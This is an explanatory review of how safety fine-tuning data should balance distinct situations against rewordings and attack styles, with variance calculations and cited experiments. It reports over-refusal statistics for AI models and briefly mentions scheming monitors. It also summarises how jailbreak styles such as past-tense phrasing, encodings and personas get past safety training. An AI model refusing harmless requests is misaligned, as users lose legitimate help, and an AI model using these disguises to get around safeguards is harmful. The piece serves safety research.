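# Breadth of situations versus depth of paraphrase in safety fine-tuning data

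## How safety training data varies and how robustness is tested

A large language model that has only been pretrained and then trained to follow instructions tends to help everyone, including people who want to commit fraud. Developers therefore add safety training, which uses examples of how the model should respond to harmful requests and to requests that only look harmful. Each example costs money to write or generate and then to check, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether the next one should cover a new situation or repeat an existing one in different wording, another language or a disguised form.

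### How a model learns to refuse

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer supplies prompts, each with the answer the model ought to give, and training makes those answers more probable by minimising the average of −log p(answer | prompt) over the examples. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents one open training pipeline, says this stage is meant to teach a model to follow instructions and produce well-formed responses. A refusal is one kind of response. The stage can also teach a model to reason from values. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) put a written safety policy next to each request, recorded a model's reasoning and answer, and then trained on both with the policy deleted from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

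Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, which replaces the reinforcement learning of earlier preference training with a cross-entropy loss, the kind that ordinary classifiers use. In safety training, the worse answer can be an unsafe answer that the model itself produced. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) collected unsafe answers from each model they wanted to make safer and paired each one with a safe answer from a different model.

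In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt instead of learning from one the developer supplies. A grader scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the safety experiment of the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a small model wrote eight answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because training can't favour some answers over others when they all have the same grade. Yuan and colleagues graded each answer for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and used the product r = h × s as the reward. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward, while a refusal that explains itself and offers a legitimate alternative can get a high one.

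Safety datasets are now large. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the training data for Olmo 3, a family of models with a public training recipe, includes about 110,000 safety examples out of 2.1 million supervised examples, and about 27,000 safety pairs out of 150,000 preference pairs for DPO.

### One request, changed one thing at a time

Developers can generate variants of a seed request, such as a user asking a model to write a job reference in a former manager's name without the manager's knowledge. The variants can differ from the seed along separate axes.

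| What changes | The example after the change |
|---|---|
| Harm category (the class of harm) | The user wants a post accusing the manager of a theft she did not commit |
| Named entity | The false signature belongs to the dean of a particular university |
| Wording | "I need a recommendation that looks like my old boss wrote it. She has no idea." |
| Attack style (a general way of disguising a request) | The user asks for the same letter as a prop in a short story |
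| Language | The user makes the original request in Swahili |
| Setting (system prompt, tools, adviser or actor) | The model is filling in a job application by itself, and the form demands a reference |
| Form of the answer | The request stays the same, but the model answer explains the problem and offers to draft an honest letter asking the manager for a reference |

Safety training data also varies in two ways that can't be seen from a single example, which are difficulty, meaning how hard it is for the model to get the case right, and the order of the examples in training.

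In the last row of the table, the prompts stay the same and only the responses vary. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements alone, on the reasons for refusing alone, and on both together. Training on the reasons alone led to fewer refusals of harmless requests at every dataset size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples.

A *situation* is a distinct case, defined by who asks for or does what, for what purpose, and in what setting. A *rewording* phrases a situation differently but keeps its intent and content. The *breadth* of a dataset is the number and spread of its distinct situations, and its *depth* is the number of versions of each. A thousand examples can cover a thousand situations once each, or fifty situations in twenty versions each. Twenty versions of one situation, such as forging a letter, overlap in what they can teach, and a simple variance formula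 quantifies the resulting loss.

Safety datasets can include many variants of each request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) turned 2,500 English seed requests into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, about 720 per seed. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that most datasets vary mainly in vocabulary, and argues that they should also deliberately vary malicious intent and attack tactics. It sorted six existing datasets into 14 harm categories and found that most of the requests fell into a few, such as violent crime and sexual content.

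The line between a new situation and a rewording is not always clear. Changing the manager to a dean barely alters the request, but changing "who knows nothing about it" to "who asked me to draft it for her to sign" turns it into ordinary office work, although only one phrase is different. Neuwinger and colleagues built their method on this fact. They remove the phrases that make a request harmful, keep the rest as a template, and fill the blanks with harmful or harmless phrases. In their tests of open models, between 60% and 100% of all unsafe answers came from templates that failed with some fillings but not others.

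Paraphrase is not a clearly defined category either. The same researchers found that paraphrasing direct requests did not make attacks succeed more often, but paraphrasing requests that were already disguised made all seven models fail more often, by up to 3.7 points. They attribute the increase to the paraphrase altering the disguise. Putting a request in the past tense, by asking how people *used to* do something, keeps the content but can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Wu and colleagues and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues both classify this as an attack style.

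As a rough test, a change creates a new situation if it alters the reason for the right answer. A false accusation is wrong for a different reason than a forged signature, so it counts as a new situation, whereas the Swahili version keeps the same reason and doesn't count. The test fails on the job-application row, where the reason is unchanged, but nobody has asked for a forgery and the model has to notice by itself that it should not commit one. That row still counts as a new situation because the definition of a situation includes the setting.

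### Two error rates and a judge

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Researchers measure over-refusal with benign look-alikes, such as the letter that the manager asked the user to draft. XSTest, a common benchmark that *Olmo 3* (2025) uses, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in form or vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts.

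A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, and some models tend to refuse too much. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of harmful prompts but refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless prompts paired with them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore treats safety as two-dimensional and rejects evaluations that report only refusal rates. Some of the refusals that Neuwinger and colleagues counted as excessive may have been right, however, because human raters agreed with only 65% of their "harmless" labels.

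Attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If one attempt works with probability p, at least one of K attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite a published comparison that gave one method 392 tries per request and the other only one. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. They also sent undisguised harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model fifty times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

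With thousands of answers to check, another model, called an *automated judge*, nearly always decides which ones were harmful. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared their judge with five people on 1,000 answers. Excluding cases that people marked as uncertain, the judge agreed with them 77.67% of the time. The people agreed with one another 75.48% of the time, so the judge's score reflects how unclear "harmful" is as much as how good the judge is.

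Errors of that size matter most when they differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each give way to half of all attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge detects 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, the measured success rate is 46%. If it detects 90% and wrongly counts 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%, so the second system looks clearly worse even though the two are equally safe.

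*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) separated the sources of variation in how often models refuse harmless prompts. The standard deviation was 1.6 points across data recipes, 1.9 across random seeds of the same training, and 4.1 across base models. If each dataset is tested with only one training run, a two-point advantage for one over another could easily be due to chance.

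### Unseen in which respect?

If a model trains on twenty versions of the forged letter, its refusal of a twenty-first is very little evidence of robustness. A *held-out test* uses material kept out of training, and its value depends on what the researchers hold out. Neuwinger and colleagues split their data by seed, putting 2,000 seeds and all their variants in the training set and the other 500 seeds and their variants in the test set. A random split of the finished prompts would have put close variants of most test prompts in the training set.

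Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues went further and used entirely different topics and attack styles for training and testing. They trained on violent crime, cybercrime, hate and three other topics, and tested on weapons and illegal substances, health, and non-violent crime, which would include the forged reference. However, two variants of one published attack method were in the training set and a third was in the test set, so one of the "unseen" styles is closely related to styles used in training. Topic and style also change together, so a failure on this test does not show which of them caused it.

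Researchers call test cases that differ from the training data *out-of-distribution*. Every test case differs from the training data somehow, so the term is meaningful only if they specify the kind of difference. For a model trained on English requests for help with fraud, a Swahili request for a fraudulent letter is new in language, while an English request for a false accusation is new in harm category. Refusing one doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse the other.

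The claim that diverse data helps models generalize also needs qualification. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested it on guard models, which read a conversation and flag misbehaviour. Training on a wider mix of failures reliably helped them catch scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. On other unseen kinds of failure, the wider mix did little or made detection worse. Guard models are classifiers and may not behave like the models they watch, but the result is a reason not to treat diversity as a single quantity.

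### Where the problem came from

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two explanations for why models with extensive safety training remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around that training. The first is that training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Wei and colleagues attributed this problem to the training objective and did not expect more data to fix it. The second explanation, *mismatched generalization*, is that pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that no safety example exercises. When a harmful request relies on one of these abilities, the model understands the request but has not learned to refuse it.

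In one demonstration that used a text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the encoded requests, so it almost never gave a harmful answer. The more capable GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third of the harmful ones. Training against a single attack style did not close the gap either. Claude v1.3, which showed signs of training against harmful role play, refused every role-play attack, but for each of 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues tried got it to answer. They could not inspect either company's training data, so the gap in coverage is inferred from the models' behaviour, though the inference is persuasive.

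In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. With no safety examples, one model responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to reduce harmfulness substantially, with no measurable loss of general ability. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as questions about killing weeds.

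The two results are compatible because Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests but not disguised ones. Phrasing mattered even among direct requests. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I...") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained on instructions did. However, each added example was also a different request, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more examples from the effect of a wider range of requests.

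Later work has cut the number of examples much further, to ten, which is evidently enough to teach a model to refuse but far too few to teach it which requests to refuse. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a reasoning model separately on ten examples from each of three safety datasets. Its average safety score rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, close to what about 1,000 examples achieved. But the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that it answered fell from 100% to between 30% and 52%. For one of the datasets, the model still answered 81% of these harmless requests after training on all 959 examples, but only 44% after training on a ten-example subset that contained only harmful requests.

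The content of safety examples can matter more than their number in larger datasets too. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose 2,400 examples to cover a wide range of safety-related features inside a model. Across nine benchmarks of safety and over-refusal, fine-tuning on this set gave better overall results than fine-tuning on sets of 19,000 to 262,000 examples. Using only its safety data or only its over-refusal data gave worse results than using both.

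The remaining question is which axis adds the most robustness, at equal cost, on cases that the training data did not contain. The number of examples is the easiest thing to hold fixed, but a machine translation of an existing request costs far less than a new situation that an expert has to think up. Neuwinger and colleagues released relatively few prompts with local entities partly because those cost more to produce. An experiment that fixes the number of examples may therefore rank the axes differently from one that fixes the total cost.

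## Why new situations and new wordings are not interchangeable

Rewording a request usually costs less than writing a new situation, so a developer needs to know how much less a rewording is worth. If a pollster interviews four people in each of 250 households, the poll is less precise than one that interviews one person in each of 1,000 households, because people who live together tend to agree. Rewordings of one request are like members of one household. A short calculation shows how much precision a developer loses by using them and when their lower cost makes up for it.

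### The variance law

Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this calculation for a similar choice. Fine-tuning datasets usually pair each prompt with a single response, even when many would be good. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* asks when a developer should collect more responses to the same prompts instead of new prompts.

Start with a fixed model and its *loss* on each example, which is higher the less probable the model finds the desired response. The loss on one example is the sum of three numbers:

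- μ, the average loss over every prompt and response that the dataset could have contained
- a, the difference between this prompt's average loss and μ
- e, the difference between the loss on this response and the prompt's average

V_between is the variance of a across prompts. V_within is the variance of e among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The developer randomly draws N prompts, then randomly draws K responses to each.

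All K responses to a prompt share the same a, so averaging over them does nothing to its variance. Their values of e are independent, so the average of e has variance V_within/K. One prompt's average loss therefore has variance V_between + V_within/K. The N prompts are also independent of one another, and averaging over them divides this by N:

variance = V_between/N + V_within/(N·K)

More responses shrink only the V_within term. However large K gets, the variance stays above V_between/N, and only new prompts lower that floor.

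The variance matters because training lowers the average loss on the dataset, while the developer cares about the average over all the cases the dataset represents. The typical difference between those two averages is the square root of the variance, so a dataset with four times the variance has about twice the error.

Next comes the price. If a prompt costs C_p and each response costs C_r, a budget B buys N = B/(C_p + K·C_r) prompts. Substituting this for N gives:

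variance = (V_between + V_within/K) · (C_p + K·C_r) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. V_between·C_r·K rises with K, because money spent on responses is no longer available for prompts, and V_within·C_p/K falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best number of responses per prompt:

K* = √( (V_within/V_between) · (C_p/C_r) )

Because of the square root, the cost of a prompt must quadruple for K* to double. K must be a whole number, and comparing K = 1 with K = 2 shows that a second response is worth its cost only if V_within/V_between is more than twice C_r/C_p.

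Amin and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation where a prompt cost four times as much as a response. The formula predicted a best K of about 5.3, and the measured loss was lowest at around six to eight. They then estimated V_within/V_between for four real datasets, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and compared training on two responses per prompt with training on one. For competitive programming, where one problem has many different solutions, the ratio was 1.10 and the second response reduced the loss on held-out responses by 10.1%. For general instructions, the ratio was 0.75 and the reduction was 2.6%. The other two datasets had ratios of 0.14 and 0.12, with reductions of 1.3% and 1.8%. Four datasets are few, and the two with the lowest ratios are in the wrong order, but the largest reduction did come from the dataset with the highest ratio, as the formula predicted.

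### From responses to rewordings

This section extends Amin and colleagues' law by replacing prompts with situations and responses with rewordings. They do not make this extension themselves, and the numbers below are only illustrative. The algebra carries over if situations are drawn independently and wordings are drawn independently within each situation. V_between then measures how much a model's loss varies from one situation to another, and V_within measures how much it varies among wordings of the same situation. N is the breadth of the dataset and K is its depth.

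Suppose V_between is 0.04 and V_within is 0.01, so that wording accounts for a fifth of the total. A developer who wants 3,000 examples could choose either of these datasets:

- 3,000 situations worded once: 0.04/3,000 + 0.01/3,000 = 1.67 × 10⁻⁵
- 300 situations worded ten times: 0.04/300 + 0.01/3,000 = 1.37 × 10⁻⁴

The deep dataset has about eight times the variance of the broad one. Its 3,000 examples are equivalent to about 366 independent ones, so ten wordings of a situation provide little more information than one. More wordings would barely help, since even an unlimited number for all 300 situations would leave the variance at 1.33 × 10⁻⁴. The developer could get the same variance from 375 situations worded once each.

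Those two datasets are the same size but don't cost the same. Suppose thinking up a situation costs 25 times as much as writing one wording of it. Then K* = √(0.25 × 25) = 2.5. The table shows the two datasets above and three others that cost about as much as the deep one. Costs are given as multiples of the price of one wording.

| Situations | Wordings of each | Examples | Cost | Variance (× 10⁻⁵) |
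|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 78,000 | 1.67 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 10,500 | 13.7 |
| 403 | 1 | 403 | 10,478 | 12.4 |
| 388 | 2 | 776 | 10,476 | 11.6 |
| 375 | 3 | 1,125 | 10,500 | 11.6 |

At equal cost, the eightfold disadvantage of ten wordings per situation shrinks to about 10%. Two or three wordings beat one, but only by about 7%. The curve is flat around its minimum, so a developer who gets the number of wordings roughly right loses very little, and the results depend mostly on how many situations the budget buys.

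Real price differences can be much larger than 25 to 1. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a human-labelled preference example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one about $0.01, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1. If the same ratio held between human-written situations and generated rewordings, with the same variances as before, K* would be 5.7, and using a single wording per situation would raise the variance by 16% over the best choice. But a model that can generate rewordings can also generate situations. If the two cost the same, K* is 0.5, which in practice means one wording per situation.

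In one experiment with paraphrases, Amin and colleagues had a model generate 1,000 items, each with four versions of a prompt and four different responses to every version. Training on one prompt and one response per item gave a held-out loss of 1.691. Adding three more responses to the same prompt lowered the loss to 1.622, and using four versions of the prompt with a different response to each did about as well, at 1.616. With four versions and near-identical responses, the loss was 1.630. Amin and colleagues conclude that redundant prompts work like extra responses only when they are paired with distinct responses. That seems too strong, since four versions with near-identical responses still gave about four-fifths of the improvement that four versions with different responses gave.

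The experiment does not compare rewordings with new situations, because no condition used the same number of examples to cover four times as many items. Some of the versions were also not rewordings. In one item, all four prompts call for a program that counts the ways to climb a staircase, but each requires a different algorithm. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as graders, applies a stricter definition, treating a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument rather than another prompt for the same one.

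Counting unique prompts can also overstate how many situations a dataset covers. Amin and colleagues point out that if a large set of prompts consists of C groups of near-equivalents, its variance floor is V_between/C. A thousand requests that cover only fifty situations therefore have the same floor as a dataset of fifty situations.

### Styles that all situations share

The multilingual dataset of Neuwinger and colleagues has about 720 variants of each of its 2,500 seeds, or 1.8 million prompts in all. With the variances above, the formula would make these equivalent to about 3,125 situations worded once each. That estimate would be misleading, because many of the variants differ in language or attack style, and the formula doesn't account for those differences.

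Treating wordings as what statisticians call *nested* within situations assumes that each situation has its own separate set of wordings. Tense, language and attack style are instead *crossed* with situations, meaning they can combine with any of them. For example, a user can ask about either a forged letter or a false accusation in the past tense.

For a crossed factor, the loss on an example is μ plus an effect of the situation, an effect of the style, and an interaction, which is whatever is peculiar to that style in that situation. If V_S, V_W and V_SW are the variances of these three effects, and the dataset has N_S situations in each of N_W styles, then:

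variance = V_S/N_S + V_W/N_W + V_SW/(N_S·N_W)

The effect of a style is the same in all N_S situations, so averaging over situations does not reduce it, just as averaging over responses did not reduce the effect of the prompt. Only using more styles reduces the effect of style. The formula is standard in generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 to study how much a measurement depends on the conditions of measurement. Applying it to safety training data is, again, an extension.

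Take V_S = 0.03, V_W = 0.01 and V_SW = 0.01, and compare two datasets of 1,000 examples:

- 1,000 situations in one style: 0.03/1,000 + 0.01/1 + 0.01/1,000 = 0.01004
- 100 situations in ten styles: 0.03/100 + 0.01/10 + 0.01/1,000 = 0.00131

The dataset with a tenth of the situations has about an eighth of the variance.

Nearly all of the 0.01004 comes from the single style, and a million situations in that style would still leave a variance of 0.01. The developer can also vary style without losing breadth by keeping all 1,000 situations and writing each in just one of the ten styles, with 100 situations per style. The variance is then 0.03/1,000 + 0.01/10 + 0.01/1,000 = 0.00104. That is lower than for 100 situations in all ten styles, although it costs more if situations are expensive.

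If every harmful request in the data is in the present tense, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in the present tense" fit the data equally well, no matter how many situations the data covers. Which rule the model learns depends on its pretraining and the training method. Some models refuse a request but answer its past-tense version, which shows that the narrower rule is a real possibility.

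The developer may not notice the problem, because data in a single style can't be used to measure how much styles differ. An error estimate based on the spread of the 1,000 examples would be about 0.00004, roughly 250 times too low. A held-out test in the same style would give the same false reassurance.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured a similar problem in evaluation research. Some researchers try to use a model's internal activations to tell whether it recognises a test. They take the difference between its activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on ordinary prompts, then score how well that difference separates other prompts of the two kinds. Noël put the same task text in 36 pairs of framings and scored four models from one family. The correlation between score and model size ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending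 on the framing.

Noël then calculated how reliably the score distinguishes the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair of framings and one sample of test items, reliability was 0.018. An unlimited number of items would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.541. These figures concern measurement, but the same arithmetic applies to training, where more of one factor can't make up for a shortage of another.

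Examples can also share a text generator. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars spent. They suggest that later examples added little new information because one small model had generated all of them and one judge had labelled them. On the helpfulness task, human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of three models, but only at a budget of $13,000.

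### Experiments with a fixed budget

Researchers studied the trade-off between breadth and depth well before 2026, on tasks unrelated to safety. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model called T0 on dozens of existing language datasets. Contributors wrote several templates for each dataset, and each template phrased the dataset's records as requests in a different way. The researchers tested T0 on kinds of task absent from its training, put each task in several wordings, and recorded the median accuracy and the spread between wordings.

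"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" tested the effect of using more templates per dataset while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Going from one template to an average of 5.7 raised the median score across prompts on 8 of 11 test datasets and narrowed the spread on 7. Adding templates that changed the task itself, such as writing a question to fit a given answer, brought the average to 8.03. The median then rose further on 9 of the 11 datasets, and the spread narrowed on 8.

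Adding datasets, by contrast, made the model more accurate without reliably making it less sensitive to wording, as one would expect if wording is a crossed factor. Going from 39 to 49 datasets raised the median on all five test datasets but narrowed the spread on only one. Going from 49 to 55 raised all five medians again and narrowed the spread on two. Sanh and colleagues note, however, that FLAN, a similar project from the same year, found that extra templates had a negligible effect, and they suggest that their own templates were more varied.

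Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, showed a cleaner trade-off in a toy task. They trained small models from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. Each example gave a rule, such as replacing "iss" with "art", and a string to apply it to, so that "mississippi" becomes "martissippi". Every training set had one million examples, but the number of rules varied, and the test used only new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule. The ability appeared abruptly at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always had it, even when each rule had only a handful of examples.

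The variance law does not predict such a threshold, since in the formula error falls smoothly as N grows. A plausible explanation is that a model can fit the training data well enough by memorising a few hundred rules, and learns the general operation only when there are too many to memorise. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of a theoretical justification as a limitation. Their result supports breadth, but for a reason outside the sampling argument, and the figure of 400 cannot be used to estimate how many situations a safety dataset needs.

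Some datasets were uneven, with most of the examples covering a few rules. This imbalance had little effect on accuracy when there were 10,000 rules or more. With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply once the imbalance became severe, because many rules were then so rare that the model was in effect training on too few rules. Safety datasets that concentrate on a few harm categories are uneven in a similar way.

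*From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), by the same three researchers, came closer to the problem of a missing style. They restricted the training rules to three strict patterns: repeated letters, repeated blocks and mirrored blocks. Models trained on one pattern never generalised to looser rules, and mixing repeated letters with repeated blocks did not help. Mixing all three patterns did help, provided there were enough rules. The models still failed with 500 rules but were highly accurate with 5,000.

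Another of their experiments crosses the rules with a second factor, the number of times the target text occurs in the string, so any rule can go with any count. The test strings had between 1 and 20 occurrences. Models trained on 2,000 rules with a single fixed count scored between 0.71 and 0.88, while a model trained on only 1,000 rules but five different counts scored 0.94. With only 200 rules, though, every model scored zero, with or without varied counts, so varying the count did not make up for a shortage of rules.

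Pretrained models showed a similar pattern on harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement. After training on few instructions, the model could only copy sentences that needed no change. In *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), a Mistral model given 50,000 algebra examples applied unseen rules better when those examples covered more rules.

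The results on practical tasks are more mixed. Replacing 2,000 of 20,000 coding examples with general instructions raised a coding model's average score from 64.2 to 67.2, but replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5. In a test of general ability, a model trained on 20,000 mathematics and coding problems averaged 39.07. Replacing half of those problems with general instructions raised the average to 44.93, whereas expanding the original dataset to 80,000 problems raised it only to 41.71.

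Most of that advantage came from an instruction-following benchmark, which tests a skill that the mathematics and coding problems did little to develop. On the remaining benchmarks, the model trained on the mixed dataset scored 49.03, while the model trained on the 80,000 problems scored 51.62. Breadth helped more than volume only where the test required something the original data lacked. The benefit of breadth in safety data may depend on the test in the same way, so controlled comparisons have to vary harm categories and attack styles separately.

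### Where the argument stops

The variance law describes sampling error for a fixed model, but training changes the model. Amin and colleagues partly address this with a second bound that holds for every model in a class at once. This bound has the same structure, with some terms that shrink only as the number of prompts grows. Neither result describes how efficiently training turns examples into behaviour.

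An exact copy of an example adds no information, so the formula gives it no value, yet developers routinely train on the same data several times. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compared two passes over about 283,000 examples with ten passes over 28,300, at equal training time. On a test of recognising paraphrases, the model trained on the larger dataset scored 86.20 and the one trained on the smaller dataset scored 82.34.

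*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite for long worked reasoning. With the number of training updates fixed, two models did better on difficult mathematics and science questions after more passes over fewer examples. Repetition can evidently help for reasons unrelated to sampling error. Rewordings might help for similar reasons, even where they are nearly worthless according to the formula.

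The law also assumes that training and test cases come from the same population. If a developer takes every situation from one generator, more examples give a more precise average over that generator's output, which may differ from what users and attackers send. For generated responses, Amin and colleagues show that if the generator's distribution differs from the intended one by at most δ, and the loss is never more than B, the expected loss can be off by up to B·δ, regardless of N and K. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the error can be as large as 0.05, whereas the sampling error for 3,000 situations worded once was about 0.004.

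Attackers make this worse because they look for a style that works rather than drawing requests at random. A low average loss over ten styles does not guarantee a low loss on an eleventh that an attacker chose because the model handles it badly.

Finally, the calculation leaves out what a pretrained model already knows. Ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse most harmful requests, which suggests that it already knew what harm is. A model that already treats two phrasings as equivalent gains little from seeing both, so V_within may be close to zero for ordinary paraphrases, but it may be large for disguised requests that the model understands but has not learned to refuse.

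Both quantities depend on the model and change during training, so a developer has to measure them on the model being trained. Amin and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 prompts with 8 to 16 responses to each, and the same design would work for situations and rewordings. The pilot would show how much the loss varies among the wordings it includes, but not the effect of styles it leaves out.

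## Harm categories and attack styles under controlled comparison

Two studies from 2025 varied harm categories and attack styles separately and reached opposite conclusions. Wu and colleagues found that more variety in the data's vocabulary, categories or attack styles made a model safer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that adding examples helped more than adding categories or styles. The teams used different starting models and training methods. They also chose their attacks differently, which may account for much of the disagreement.

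### Wording, category and style, one at a time

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which had no safety training. To make the data, they had an uncensored model invent scenarios in 14 harm categories, then personas who might appear in those scenarios, and finally harmful requests in each persona's voice. GPT-4o mini wrote the safe answers. The resulting set, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 direct requests. They then disguised requests from Core to make a second set, TRIDENT-Edge. In testing, a judge scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so a looser definition would have given higher attack success rates.

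To test the effect of wording, the researchers made two versions of Core with less varied language. For Rewrite, the uncensored model put requests into simpler vocabulary while keeping their intent. For Screen, the researchers selected requests that shared many phrases. They trained separately on 3,000 examples each from Rewrite, Screen and Core. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the attack success rate was 27% before training, 19% after training on either Rewrite or Screen, and 12% after training on Core. One of the benchmarks came from Core, but leaving it out barely changes the averages.

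Screen is weak evidence about wording because requests that share phrases often share a subject too, so selecting them removes situations along with vocabulary. Rewrite is a better control because each request keeps its intent, but simplifying a request can also remove detail. For example, a request to forge a reference from a hospital's head of nursing for a night-shift post may become just a request to forge a reference, so several different situations may end up as the same request. The researchers also sampled the 3,000 examples separately for each set, so the sets may not contain the same requests. Some of the seven-point gap between Rewrite and Core probably comes from these differences rather than from vocabulary.

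The experiment on harm categories compared training on two categories, violent and non-violent crime, with training on all 14. The researchers used only requests of 20 to 50 tokens to keep the wording similar. Both sets made the model safer in every category. The model trained on two categories did somewhat better on those two and worse on the others. At a fixed size, a set covering 14 categories has only a seventh as many examples of each, so the broad set's disadvantage on the two crime categories was small.

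The two-category set was also broader than it sounds. Wu and colleagues' non-violent crime category includes fraud, forgery, labour trafficking, smuggling, drug crime and insider trading. When they mapped all the requests by similarity, the other 12 categories formed distinct clusters, while violent and non-violent crime spread across the whole map. Because even the two-category set was broad, the comparison may understate what a model loses when its training data is narrow.

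To compare attack styles, the researchers made three sets of disguised prompts from the same requests. The first put every request in the past tense. The second used ReNeLLM, a published method that combines paraphrase, restructuring and misspelling. The third, mixed set used the versions of those requests in Edge, which draws on six styles: past tense, ReNeLLM, encoding, embedding in computer code, translation into less common languages, and writing as a persona.

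| Attack success rate (%) | Before training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| XSTest, in the past tense | 41 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| AdvBench, with personas | 44 | 49 | 36 | 9 |
| StrongREJECT | 25 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35 | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| DAN (human-written jailbreak templates) | 49 | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| JailbreakV (assorted jailbreaks) | 45 | 28 | 24 | 19 |
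| Average | 37 | 24 | 20 | 10 |

The mixture was best or joint best on every test. It even beat past-tense training on past-tense requests, although only some of its examples could have been in the past tense. Coverage of styles cannot explain that result, so either the variety taught the model a more general rule or the mixed set had some other advantage.

The mixed set also had the advantage of harder attacks. Wu and colleagues built Edge by disguising each request in all six styles, choosing one result at random, and keeping it only if it got past Llama 3.1. They describe no such filter for the single-style sets. Against the earlier Llama 3 model of the same size, prompts from Edge succeeded 81% of the time, while Core requests in any one style succeeded between 27% and 42% of the time. The researchers attribute this difference to the combination of styles. But each prompt in Edge uses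 only one of the six styles, so an unfiltered mixture should succeed about as often as the average single style, which is 34%. The filter probably accounts for most of the gap between 34% and 81%. If a model learns more from attacks that work, the mixed set would have done well even without its variety.

The choice of tests also gave the mixture an advantage. Its biggest lead was on requests with personas, a style that it contained and the single-style sets did not. That result shows, unsurprisingly, that training on a style helps against the same style. DAN and JailbreakV are fairer tests of transfer because the researchers did not build them with the six training methods. The mixture led ReNeLLM by only six points on DAN and five on JailbreakV.

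Variety of style may still have helped, since ReNeLLM combines several techniques and training on it worked better on average than training on the past tense alone. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty. All of its tests also use harmful requests, so it cannot show whether the safer models refused more harmless ones.

### More examples or more variety

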